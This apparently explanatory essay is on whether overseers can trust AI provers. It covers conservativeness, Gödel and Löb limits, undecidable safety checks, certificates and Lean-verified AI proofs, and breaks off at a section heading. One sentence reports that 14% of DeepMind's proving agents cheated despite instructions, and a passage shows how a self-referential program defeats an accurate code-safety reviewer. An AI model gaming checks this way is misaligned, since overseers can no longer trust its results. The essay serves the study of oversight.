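An overseer that accepts Peano arithmetic can also assume that ZFC is consistent. The four-step argument then allows it to accept every Π₁ claim that ZFC proves. This assumption is far weaker than accepting the axioms of ZFC as true, because the overseer does not have to believe that infinite sets exist.

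The evidence for this assumption is mostly inductive. In *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel's theorem, and inductive evidence*, Paseau explains why philosophers generally think Gödel's theorem defeats Hilbert's view of abstract mathematics as an instrument, since elementary mathematics cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that of anything stronger. But mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and an overseer may reasonably count that as evidence that it is consistent. Like any track record, it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, such as proofs that no person would have thought to write.

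Another way to justify a theory is to prove its consistency from a different principle. Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using finitary reasoning plus induction along a particular ordering of finite expressions that is much longer than the ordering 0, 1, 2 and so on. An overseer who accepts Gentzen's principle may accept every Π₁ claim that Peano arithmetic proves. The overseer then relies on that principle instead of on Peano arithmetic, and people disagree about which is more obvious.

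The philosopher Michael Detlefsen argues that Hilbert never needed conservativeness. On this view, ideal methods may prove real statements that finitary reasoning cannot, provided that they never prove one that conflicts with finitary reasoning. This suits an overseer, who consults a stronger prover to learn things it could not have proved itself. But the overseer still has to know that the methods never produce such a conflict. A theory with this property is consistent, so Gödel's theorem again prevents the overseer from proving by finitary means that the methods have it, unless consistency can be formalised in some other way, as Detlefsen also argues. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry doubts that Hilbert would have accepted the alternatives.

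### Stronger axioms that are safe to use

Some powerful theories do turn out to be conservative. Gödel–Bernays class theory (GB) adds to ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, a second kind of object called a class. Classes include collections too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. Enayat (2025), in *The Mostowski Bridge*, traces to Ilse Novak and Andrzej Mostowski in 1950 the proof that GB says nothing new about sets:

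1. Suppose GB proves some statement about sets that ZF does not prove.
2. Then some structure satisfies all the axioms of ZF but makes the statement false. Such a structure exists for any statement that a theory fails to prove.
3. Add to this structure, as classes, all the collections that one can define by a formula about its sets. The enlarged structure satisfies the axioms of GB.
4. The sets have not changed, so the statement is still false. But GB proves the statement, so it must be true in every structure that satisfies GB, which is a contradiction.

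A similar argument shows that the theory ACA₀ is conservative over Peano arithmetic. ACA₀ adds sets of numbers, including every set definable by a formula about numbers. So an overseer who accepts only Peano arithmetic can accept any fact about whole numbers that a model proves in ACA₀.

The four steps above reason about infinite structures, which a cautious overseer might reject. Enayat points out that other proofs work only with strings of symbols and need at most a small part of Peano arithmetic. An overseer can verify these without using the disputed axioms.

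The best-known positive result concerns a still more cautious overseer, one who accepts only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). PRA deals with functions calculated by simple step-by-step rules, and it makes no use of infinite collections. The philosopher William Tait argued that PRA captures exactly the reasoning that Hilbert considered finitary. Others disagree about what counts as finitary, and Georg Kreisel's analysis allows as much as Peano arithmetic, so it is open to dispute which reasoning needs no defence.

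The theory WKL₀ adds to PRA infinite sets and weak König's lemma, which says that every infinite tree of finite sequences of 0s and 1s contains an infinite path. There may be no method for calculating the path. Harvey Friedman proved that WKL₀ is nevertheless conservative over PRA for Π₂ claims, and Wilfried Sieg later gave a finitary procedure that converts any WKL₀ proof of such a claim into a PRA proof.

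WKL₀ is strong enough for much of ordinary mathematics. It proves, for example, that a continuous function on a closed, bounded rectangle reaches a maximum, and that differential equations of a common type have solutions. Simpson estimated that at least 85% of existing mathematics fits into WKL₀ or other theories that are conservative over PRA in the same way. Number theorists often use contour integration, a technique from calculus with complex numbers, to prove facts about whole numbers. Simpson notes that any Π₂ claim they prove this way also has a proof in PRA.

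Mathematicians sometimes have to rewrite a proof before the conservation result applies to it. The textbook proof that differential equations have solutions uses a lemma that requires ACA₀, which is not conservative over PRA. Simpson found a much more difficult proof that works in WKL₀. An overseer could similarly ask a model to prove its conclusion again from weaker axioms.

Conservativeness does not show that the weaker theory, PRA, is safe. PRA can prove that WKL₀ is consistent if PRA is, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove outright that WKL₀ is consistent, because WKL₀ includes PRA. The overseer learns that the infinite sets add no risk, but it still has to trust PRA. Simpson also grants that the result gives no extra confidence that a proof in WKL₀ is formally correct, so the overseer or a program still has to check every line.

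### When the proof of conservativeness needs trust

Pakhomov (2026), in *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀*, showed that WKL₀ remains conservative over PRA for Π₂ claims when a further principle is added. Roughly, the principle is that for any formula, every set of numbers belongs to some listable family of sets in which the formula holds of the same things as it does among all sets. Pakhomov had not expected such a strong principle to be conservative, and obtained the result with Anthropic's model Fable 5. The model suggested a central idea for the construction but could not get the details of the main technical lemma right, so Pakhomov worked out that proof.

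The proof of conservativeness is far from finitary, because it builds an uncountable sequence of larger and larger structures. The weakest assumption from which Pakhomov could derive the result is that second-order arithmetic is 1-consistent. Second-order arithmetic is a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that is much stronger than Peano arithmetic. An overseer who grants this assumption can already accept every Π₂ claim that second-order arithmetic proves, so the theorem gives it little further reassurance. An overseer who accepts only PRA cannot yet use the theorem. Pakhomov leaves open whether it has a finitary proof. Friedman's original argument for WKL₀ also used infinite structures, and finitary proofs came later.

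### Adding a notion of truth

It can be very hard to tell from an axiom's appearance whether adding it is conservative. Suppose a model extends Peano arithmetic with the word "true", applied to statements about numbers, and adopts these axioms:

- An equation is true if both sides have the same value.
- "Not A" is true exactly when A is not true.
- "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true.
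- "Some number has property P" is true exactly when "n has property P" is true for some number n.

The theory with these axioms added is conservative over Peano arithmetic, meaning it proves no arithmetical statement that Peano arithmetic doesn't already prove. In particular, it doesn't prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. One could try to prove consistency by induction: the axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so every line of every proof is true, and 0 = 1 is not a theorem because it is not true. But this requires induction for a property defined using the word "true", and Peano arithmetic has induction only for properties expressed in its original vocabulary.

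If the model also adopts induction for properties that mention truth, the argument succeeds and the theory is no longer conservative. According to *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013), even induction limited to properties checkable by searching up to a fixed bound is enough to prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.

Some additions that break conservativeness look trivial. The axioms above deal with an "or" between two statements. One such addition covers lists of every finite length, and says that if a list of statements joined by "or" is true, then at least one statement on the list is true. Enayat notes that adding this is not conservative, but that adding the converse instead, that the whole list is true if one of its statements is, remains conservative.

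Safe additions can also become unsafe in combination. Enayat describes two principles that one can add to ZF along with the basic truth axioms. The first is that anything that follows logically from true statements is true. The second is that ZF's replacement axioms, of which there are infinitely many, are all true. Each principle is conservative over ZF when added without the other, but together they prove that ZF is consistent, which ZF cannot prove if it is consistent. So an overseer who has approved two extensions separately needs a new proof before approving both together.

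Conservative truth predicates have a practical use in automated reasoning. Induction in Peano arithmetic is an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula, and many theorem-proving programs accept only a finite list. Schoisswohl and Kovács use a truth predicate to replace the list with the single axiom that induction is true for every formula. In their tests this did not generally outperform methods built into the programs, but it helped in some cases. Users can accept what the programs prove in the original vocabulary without believing anything about the added truth predicate.

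### Proofs too long to write

If T is conservative over S, the overseer's theory S can also prove the conclusion, but the proof may be far too long to write down. Gödel observed in 1936 that moving to a stronger theory can shorten some proofs by more than any given computable function. The stronger theories in his examples were not conservative, because they also proved new statements in the weaker theory's language, but later work found that conservative extensions can shorten proofs enormously too.

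*Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) summarises results by the logician Pavel Pudlák on how much shorter proofs can be in GB than in ZF, and in ACA₀ than in Peano arithmetic. In both cases, the difference in length can grow like the function that starts at 1 and at each step raises 2 to the power of the previous value. Its first five values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the sixth has 19,729 digits. Logicians call this super-exponential speed-up.

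The standard examples are statements of the form "no proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic is shorter than n bits". For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can in principle prove this by checking every shorter string, but the length of its shortest proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. *Models of Positive Truth* (2017) explains how certain stronger theories avoid these long proofs. They prove the statement for all numbers in an initial segment of the natural numbers, and then need only a short proof that a particular enormous n lies in that segment.

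Caldon and Ignjatović (2005) show in *On mathematical instrumentalism* that the problem arises even close to Hilbert's starting point. IΣ₁, a small part of Peano arithmetic with induction only for simple properties, is conservative over PRA but has super-exponential speed-up over it. Theories like WKL₀ have only polynomial speed-up over IΣ₁, meaning that the shortest proof in IΣ₁ is at most a fixed power of the length of the proof in the stronger theory. So WKL₀ shortens proofs mostly through induction, and comparatively little through its infinite sets.

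Two safe extensions of a theory can differ greatly in how much they shorten proofs, as truth predicates show. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło, 2019) proves that the basic truth axioms give at most polynomial speed-up over Peano arithmetic, and describes an efficient algorithm for converting the proofs into Peano arithmetic proofs. Adding the statement that all of Peano arithmetic's induction axioms are true keeps the theory conservative but makes the speed-up super-exponential.

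| Theory the prover uses | Theory the overseer accepts | Conclusions the overseer may accept | How much longer its own proof may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| WKL₀ | PRA | Π₂ claims | Super-exponentially |
| WKL₀ with Pakhomov's principle | PRA | Π₂ claims, if second-order arithmetic is 1-consistent | At least super-exponentially |
| ACA₀ | Peano arithmetic | All claims about numbers | Super-exponentially |
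| GB | ZF | All claims about sets | Super-exponentially |
| Basic truth axioms | Peano arithmetic | All claims about numbers | Polynomially |
| Basic truth axioms, plus "all induction axioms are true" | Peano arithmetic | All claims about numbers | Super-exponentially |

These are worst cases, and many individual proofs may convert without much growth. Kowalik (2025), in *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory*, argues that a conservation result therefore raises the further question of how feasible the proofs in the weaker theory are.

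When a proof in T is easy to convert into a proof in S, the overseer can ask the model for the proof in S and check it directly. It then has to accept only the axioms that proof uses, whether or not anyone has proved T conservative over S. When the proof in S is too long to write, the overseer must rely on the proof of conservativeness to know that one exists, and must also assume that whatever S proves is true. S cannot prove this last assumption, though it may seem harmless to someone who already accepts every axiom of S.

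## What do the incompleteness theorems rule out?

A consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list cannot prove that everything it proves is true, even if that assumption seems harmless to someone who accepts the axioms. This follows from Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems of 1931 and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Several recent papers derive limits on AI oversight from these theorems or from closely related results in the theory of computation, and some of them claim more than the theorems support.

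### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Formal statements and proofs are strings of symbols, so one can number them and turn claims about what S proves into claims about whole numbers. Gödel used this to construct an arithmetical statement G that S proves to be equivalent to "S does not prove G". His first theorem is that a consistent S does not prove G:

1. Suppose S proves G. The proof is a finite list that S can verify by calculation, so S also proves "S proves G".
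2. S also proves "S does not prove G", because that is equivalent to G.
3. These two statements contradict each other, so a consistent S does not prove G. This makes G true.

If S is 1-consistent, it cannot prove that G is false either. J. Barkley Rosser later found a statement that S can neither prove nor refute, assuming only that S is consistent.

The second theorem comes from carrying out the same argument inside S. The three steps use only elementary reasoning about finite lists, so S proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent S cannot do. A consistent S therefore does not prove its own consistency.

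Löb's theorem extends this to individual statements. If S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S already proves A. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A". Add the axiom "A is false" to S, and call the new theory S′.
2. S′ proves that S does not prove A, since otherwise A would be true.
3. If S does not prove A, then adding "A is false" to S causes no contradiction. S′ can reproduce this reasoning, so S′ proves that S′ is consistent.
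4. By Gödel's second theorem, S′ is inconsistent. "A is false" therefore contradicts the axioms of S, which means that S proves A.

An overseer who reasons in S can derive "if S proves A, then A" only for statements A that it can already prove. It cannot derive the general rule that whatever S proves is true, because one instance of the rule is "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the consistency of S.

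The overseer also cannot derive the rule for a stronger theory. Suppose the prover uses a theory T that includes all the axioms of S. If S proved that whatever T proves is true, S would also prove that T never proves 0 = 1. Every proof in S is also a proof in T, so S would have proved its own consistency. This holds even if T is only slightly stronger than S. The conservation results in the previous section do not conflict with this limit, because they show only that T is safe if S is.

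Even if S could prove its own soundness, the proof would give the overseer little reason to trust S, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent and that all its theorems are true. The overseer's reasons for trusting S have to come from somewhere else, such as understanding the axioms or long experience with them.

### Adding trust as an axiom

An overseer that trusts S can adopt the missing statements as new axioms. The reflection principle for S consists of all statements of the form "if S proves A, then A". Adding it to S gives a stronger theory, S₁, which proves that S is consistent and that G is true. But the incompleteness theorems apply to S₁ too, so S₁ does not prove its own reflection principle. Adding that principle gives S₂, and so on.

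Each addition is a new premise. Someone who believes the axioms of S has good reason to accept it, but that reason is only as strong as their confidence in those axioms. The additions also give limited help with a much stronger prover. No theory in the sequence S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on proves that ZFC is consistent, however many times an overseer adds reflection to Peano arithmetic. ZFC proves all the axioms of these theories, so if one of them proved ZFC consistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

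Alan Turing in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962 studied what happens when such sequences continue past the finite stages. One can combine S₁, S₂, S₃ and all the later finite stages into a single theory, add a further principle to it, and carry on. Turing showed that for every true Π₁ claim, some sequence of this kind includes a proof of it just after the finite stages. Feferman showed that, with a stronger reflection principle, every true statement of arithmetic can be proved this way.

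This gets around Gödel's theorem only if one knows which sequence to follow. Describing an infinite stage requires a program that lists the stages before it, and there are many such programs. For each claim that no number has property P, Turing's proof uses a program that lists the stages correctly only if no number has P. An overseer would have to know that the program is correct before trusting the result, which is as hard as knowing the original claim.

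### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an action will achieve its goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when such an agent would approve building a similar one. If the successor follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory S, the first agent knows that the successor will act only when S proves that the action achieves the goal. Because it does not know in advance which actions these will be, it can approve the successor only by inferring that any action S proves will achieve the goal really will achieve it. Löb's theorem blocks this inference. The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, whose soundness it can prove, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

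An overseer deciding whether to accept everything a prover will conclude is in a similar position. The difficulty arises even when both use the same axioms. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the example of a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that S proves A, but not that A is true. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

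Weaver shows that it is not enough to let the machine act when it knows that S proves A. The machine might prove "either A is true or S proves A" without being able to prove either part. It might also prove that S proves A(n) for each number n, yet be unable to prove that A(n) holds for all n. For example, let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If n doesn't encode such a proof, S can confirm this by calculation. If n does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). S can follow this argument, so it can prove that it proves A(n) for each n. But the statement that A(n) holds for all n says that S is consistent, which S cannot prove if it is consistent.

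Weaver's proposed repair adds the term "assertible" to the theory. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. One axiom lets the machine infer "A is assertible" from A, but no axiom allows the reverse. The extended theory proves that everything it proves is assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the theory still cannot prove that it is consistent. The designers then resolve all the cases above by giving the machine a rule that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too.

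The machine now acts on a statement it has not proved, so someone has to justify the new rule. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the extended theory never proves a false arithmetical statement to be assertible. The consistency of S is not enough to guarantee this. If S is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", then S is consistent, but the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The designers therefore rely on the soundness of S, which the machine still cannot prove.

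A successor that takes actions is harder to approve, because the first agent must endorse all its future judgments at once. Weaver suggests avoiding this problem by restricting the successor to proving theorems. His alternative lets each agent act when it has proved that success is assertible to a certain number of levels, where two levels would mean it is assertible that success is assertible. Each agent's number is one lower than its predecessor's, which makes its standard stricter. No ordinary whole number can go down by one forever, so these numbers have no definite values, though the axioms about them are consistent. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists for the problem as posed.

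These difficulties apply to agents that require proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not stop an agent that reasons with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. Their theorem, according to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs (logical omniscience), and an overseer with that ability would not need a prover.

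### Estimates instead of proofs

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a kind of reasoning that could help an overseer with limited abilities. It describes a "heuristic estimator", which takes a statement and a set of arguments and always gives a probability, whereas a proof checker either accepts a proof or leaves the statement undecided. New arguments can change the probability. The estimator treats two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think they are related.

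For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which suggests there are infinitely many such pairs of primes. Mathematicians have since found correlations that raise this estimate by about 30%. The same calculation for x and x + 1 gives a badly wrong answer until one notices that one of the two numbers is always even.

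Gödel's method still rules out an estimator that eventually becomes certain of every true statement. The method constructs a statement that is true exactly when the estimator doesn't become certain of it. If the estimator becomes certain of this statement, the statement is false. Otherwise, the statement is true and the estimator has missed it. But Christiano and colleagues know of no such argument against a weaker requirement, that no set of arguments should permanently drive the probability of a true statement to zero. Under this requirement, whenever arguments made a true statement look impossible, a counterargument would exist that raised its probability again.

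This was a hope rather than a method when Christiano and colleagues wrote the paper, because no one had an estimator with all the properties they wanted. They name the consistency of strong axiom systems as the best candidate for an exception, and an overseer would want to estimate that consistency when a prover uses such a system. Arguments can also mislead. A simple independence estimate gives probability 1 that some positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, but none do. Noticing that each solution would generate others, and that every large solution would come from a smaller one, removes the error. An overseer who hears only the arguments that a prover selects may never learn of such a correction. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them.

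### Systems that are accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's argument directly to AI systems. They prove that no system can have all three of these properties:

- Accurate: the system never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- Trusted: some group of people assume that the system is accurate, whatever their reasons.
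- Human-level: whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest case, a system A receives a program and has to determine whether it always halts, meaning that it eventually stops on every input. A answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", and never takes forever to do so. Consider a program D with these instructions:

1. Run A on the text of D.
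2. If A answers "yes", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

A programmer can write D because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text. If A answers "yes" when asked whether D halts, D loops forever and the answer is false. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes", so D always halts. This argument gives anyone who assumes that A is accurate a short proof that D halts. A can never answer "yes" itself, so it is not human-level.

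The full proof does not assume that A always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan replace D with a program that receives another program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. If it finds that the record is genuine and ends in "yes", it runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, P always halts when a genuine record ends in "yes", so the new program always halts too. But if a genuine record showed A answering "yes" about the new program, that program would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible, so A can never answer "yes" about it. The proof also covers systems that answer at random, because any answer with a positive probability appears in some genuine record.

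The method works for other properties, including safety. Suppose A reviews code for harmful behaviour, and a program runs A on the program's own code, does something harmful if A classifies it as harmless, and otherwise does nothing harmful. If A is accurate, it cannot classify this program as harmless, even though the program is harmless. In a finite version, for any time limit T, some program does not halt within T steps, and people who trust A have a short proof of this, but A cannot confirm it without running for nearly T steps.

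Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement that A never makes a mistake. Suppose A answers "halts" with probability p. They call A calibrated if, whenever p is above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". Their program runs A many times on the program's own text to test whether p is above one half. If so, the program loops forever, and if p is below one half, it stops. The test is wrong at most 1% of the time unless p is exactly one half.

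- If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1% of the time.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the test rarely finishes, and the program halts at most 10% of the time.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts at least 99% of the time.

A is not calibrated in any of these cases, so a calibrated A never answers "halts", even though the program halts at least 99% of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always answers "don't know". Their argument does not quite show this, because A could answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time and still count as calibrated. Their main point still holds, since A cannot give the right answer.

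This result depends largely on the definitions. A system that solved every problem anyone had ever posed, except D, would not count as human-level. The definition of trust also lets the human's proof assume, without evidence, that A is accurate. If people believe this only because A has a good record, then their belief that D halts rests only on that record. A cannot safely make the same assumption, because it would then follow the same argument, answer "yes" and be wrong.

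The human has an advantage because D depends on A's answer and not on the human's. If a program waited for a particular person's verdict and looped forever when they answered "yes", that person could not correctly answer "yes", but someone else who trusted them could. A second AI system could also solve D by assuming that A is accurate. The theorem therefore limits what a system can correctly say about programs that use its own answers, and we can infer little from it about the relative abilities of humans and machines.

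Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their examples are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that self-referring calls to an AI system may not be implausible once systems have general-purpose capabilities. Training a new version of A to recognise D does not remove the limit, because one can write another program that the new version fails on.

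Panigrahy and Sharan claim less than the philosopher J. R. Lucas did in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose did later. Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see the truth of Gödel's statement for any formal system, so human thought must exceed any machine's. A standard objection is that people can see only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and they cannot be certain that their own reasoning is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan make the assumption explicit and do not claim that humans can solve problems no machine can.

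A can be accurate in their sense only because it may answer "don't know". Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that this option matters even for some basic arithmetical problems. A system can always be right about these problems if it accepts only one wording of each, but it will be wrong infinitely often if it accepts every equivalent wording and always answers.

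### Why there is no general test for safety

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none have. This limit applies to safety. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program is safe. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program that runs M on w in isolation and then does something unsafe. The new program is safe if and only if M never halts on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

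Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that no infallible, complete and fast algorithm can certify a highly capable AI as safe. Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to answer the objection that real computers are finite, so one could in principle check every state a computer can reach. According to the theorem, no program can list all the statements of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") that are true in every finite structure, meaning a finite set of objects with relations between them.

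The proof again uses halting. If a program M halts, we can write its whole run as a finite table. So the statement "this is not a complete, halting run of M" holds in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A program that listed every statement that holds in all finite structures would eventually list this one if M never halts. If M does halt, running it at the same time would show that, so the two together would solve the halting problem.

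Trakhtenbrot's theorem covers structures of every finite size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can check any single finite structure in principle, but points out that this may take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for anyone to search. This is a serious practical problem, but it is different from undecidability.

All these theorems concern methods that must give the right answer for every program or every structure. They do not show that a particular AI system cannot be proved safe. Engineers can build a system that is easy to reason about and prove something about that system alone. They can sometimes also prove a design safe on computers of every size, since Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all statements. Gumbau Mezquita says that whether a particular system will fail is an empirical question, but the paper's title and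 much of its argument suggest a wider conclusion.

Gumbau Mezquita claims that even when a self-modifying system is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Another problem with this claim is that the theorem behind it is about whether the modification leaves the system's status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. That question can be undecidable just because no algorithm can tell whether the system was safe to begin with, so the theorem doesn't establish the claim about systems known to be safe.

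In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification makes the program answer only when the input is 0. The modified program is never safe, so an algorithm can correctly judge its safety by always answering "no". The paper's conclusion that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate therefore does not follow. A system could, for instance, keep changing without losing its certificate by accepting only modifications that come with a proof of safety.

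### Certificates for a single conclusion

A certificate is evidence for a single conclusion, and the overseer can check this evidence without trusting the prover that supplied it. If a program halts on some input, a record of its run is a certificate. The overseer checks that the starting state is correct, that each step follows from the previous one, and that the run ends with the program halting. Even a very weak theory of arithmetic proves that such a program halts, so the overseer and prover do not need to agree about stronger axioms.

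The record of a program's run may be too long to write down. A prover might instead offer a short proof, in a stronger theory, that the program halts. The overseer can check the proof, but it must also trust that the theory is 1-consistent, not merely consistent.

A certificate that a program never halts has to be a proof about all of its steps, because there is no final step to show and a record of the first billion steps does not rule out that the program halts later. Some of these proofs are easy. For example, a program that starts at 1 and adds 2 until it reaches an even number never halts, because adding 2 to an odd number always gives another odd number.

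For any sound theory the overseer accepts, there are programs that never halt but that the theory cannot prove never halt. Otherwise, one could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all the theory's proofs, since either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does. This argument is another way to prove Gödel's first theorem. His second theorem gives a specific example, a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in the overseer's own theory.

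| What the program does | Does it halt? | Possible certificate | What the overseer has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies two given numbers | Yes | A record of the run | The rules for each step |
| Adds 2, starting from 1, until it reaches an even number | No | A proof that the number is always odd | Elementary arithmetic |
| Searches for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³ | No | A proof that no solution exists | Peano arithmetic |
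| Searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic | No, if Peano arithmetic is consistent | A proof in ZFC | Axioms or principles beyond Peano arithmetic |
| Searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC | No, if ZFC is consistent | A proof from still stronger axioms | Those stronger axioms |

The certificates for the last two programs convince only an overseer that accepts the extra axioms. A proof can depend on trust in an AI system A in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that halts only if A outputs that the program never halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that this program never halts, but the proof is of no use to someone who does not make that assumption.

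An overseer can therefore ask the prover for a certificate with each conclusion and answer "don't know" if it receives none it can accept. Bastounis and colleagues show that this can work well for the arithmetical problems they study. They describe a system that takes a time limit and returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has only one correct answer.

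Proof-carrying code is a version of this for software, in which a program comes with a formal proof that it is safe to run. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI under this rule could not take safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity. Developers can avoid some of these cases by writing programs that are easy to certify. For example, if every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, the overseer can confirm without running the program that it halts.

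## How far do machine-checked proofs solve the problem?

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a strong form of a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Someone reading one line a second without a break would need about 200 days to finish it. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported on 21 November that more than 175,000 modules of the proof had passed formal checks by computer, including those of two independent verifiers.

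Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case of a weak overseer confirming a conclusion it could never have reached. The checking program has no mathematical insight, but it checks every step. It therefore works for arguments that a single error can invalidate, where checking only a sample of the steps would provide almost no assurance.

### How a proof assistant works

The proof is written in Lean, the best-known proof assistant. A statement in Lean describes what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an expression that fits that description. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

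Suppose a prover must show that if "A and B" is true, then so is "B and A". It can submit a function that takes a pair (a, b) and returns (b, a). Lean determines that a proves A and b proves B, so (b, a) proves "B and A", and accepts the function. If the function returned (a, b), it would prove "A and B" instead of "B and A", and Lean would reject it. Long proofs consist of very many steps about as simple as this.

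Lean's kernel, a program of a few thousand lines, makes these comparisons. The expressions are usually written by other programs, including AI models. Mistakes in those programs don't put the result at risk, because the kernel checks the finished expression from scratch. Its verdict depends only on the statement and the proof, so even a brilliant or dishonest prover gains nothing by writing persuasively. This is a practical advantage. The Next Web reports that when DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, 14% cheated despite instructions not to.

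If the kernel is correct, the check is sound as a protocol, with no probability of error. Its completeness is weaker, because a prover with a correct argument fails until someone translates the argument into Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of them. But translation is speeding up quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in early September, in 11 days and 13 million lines. By 9 November the company could do the same work in 30 hours.

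### Three proofs from autumn 2026

OpenAI's October release included a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding an answer slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof came with a Lean certificate at a time when apparently no human had understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read "without AI help". Moshkovitz had to ask an OpenAI model what one central component of the proof was supposed to do, and the model put the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

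On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. They put the proof into Lean the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a unit line segment in every direction. OpenAI published both versions of the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts would still have to turn into understanding.

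Anthropic's counterexample for the invariant subspace problem, published on 2 December, has had an unusually thorough outside check. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and operators move the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. The problem is whether every operator on a Hilbert space that stretches lengths by at most a fixed factor must map some closed subspace into itself, apart from the whole space and the single point zero. A Claude model constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

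*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files in an isolated environment, traced it back through all 55,855 definitions and theorems it depends on, and found no gaps and no unusual axioms. Two preprints from 2023, one by Per Enflo and one by Charles Neville, had claimed to prove that no counterexample exists. Ordinarily, specialists would have had to work through all three long arguments to find out who was wrong. Unless there is an error in Lean or its library of definitions, the formal proof shows that both preprints are wrong, and nobody had to find their mistakes first.

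### Does the formal statement mean what its author intended?

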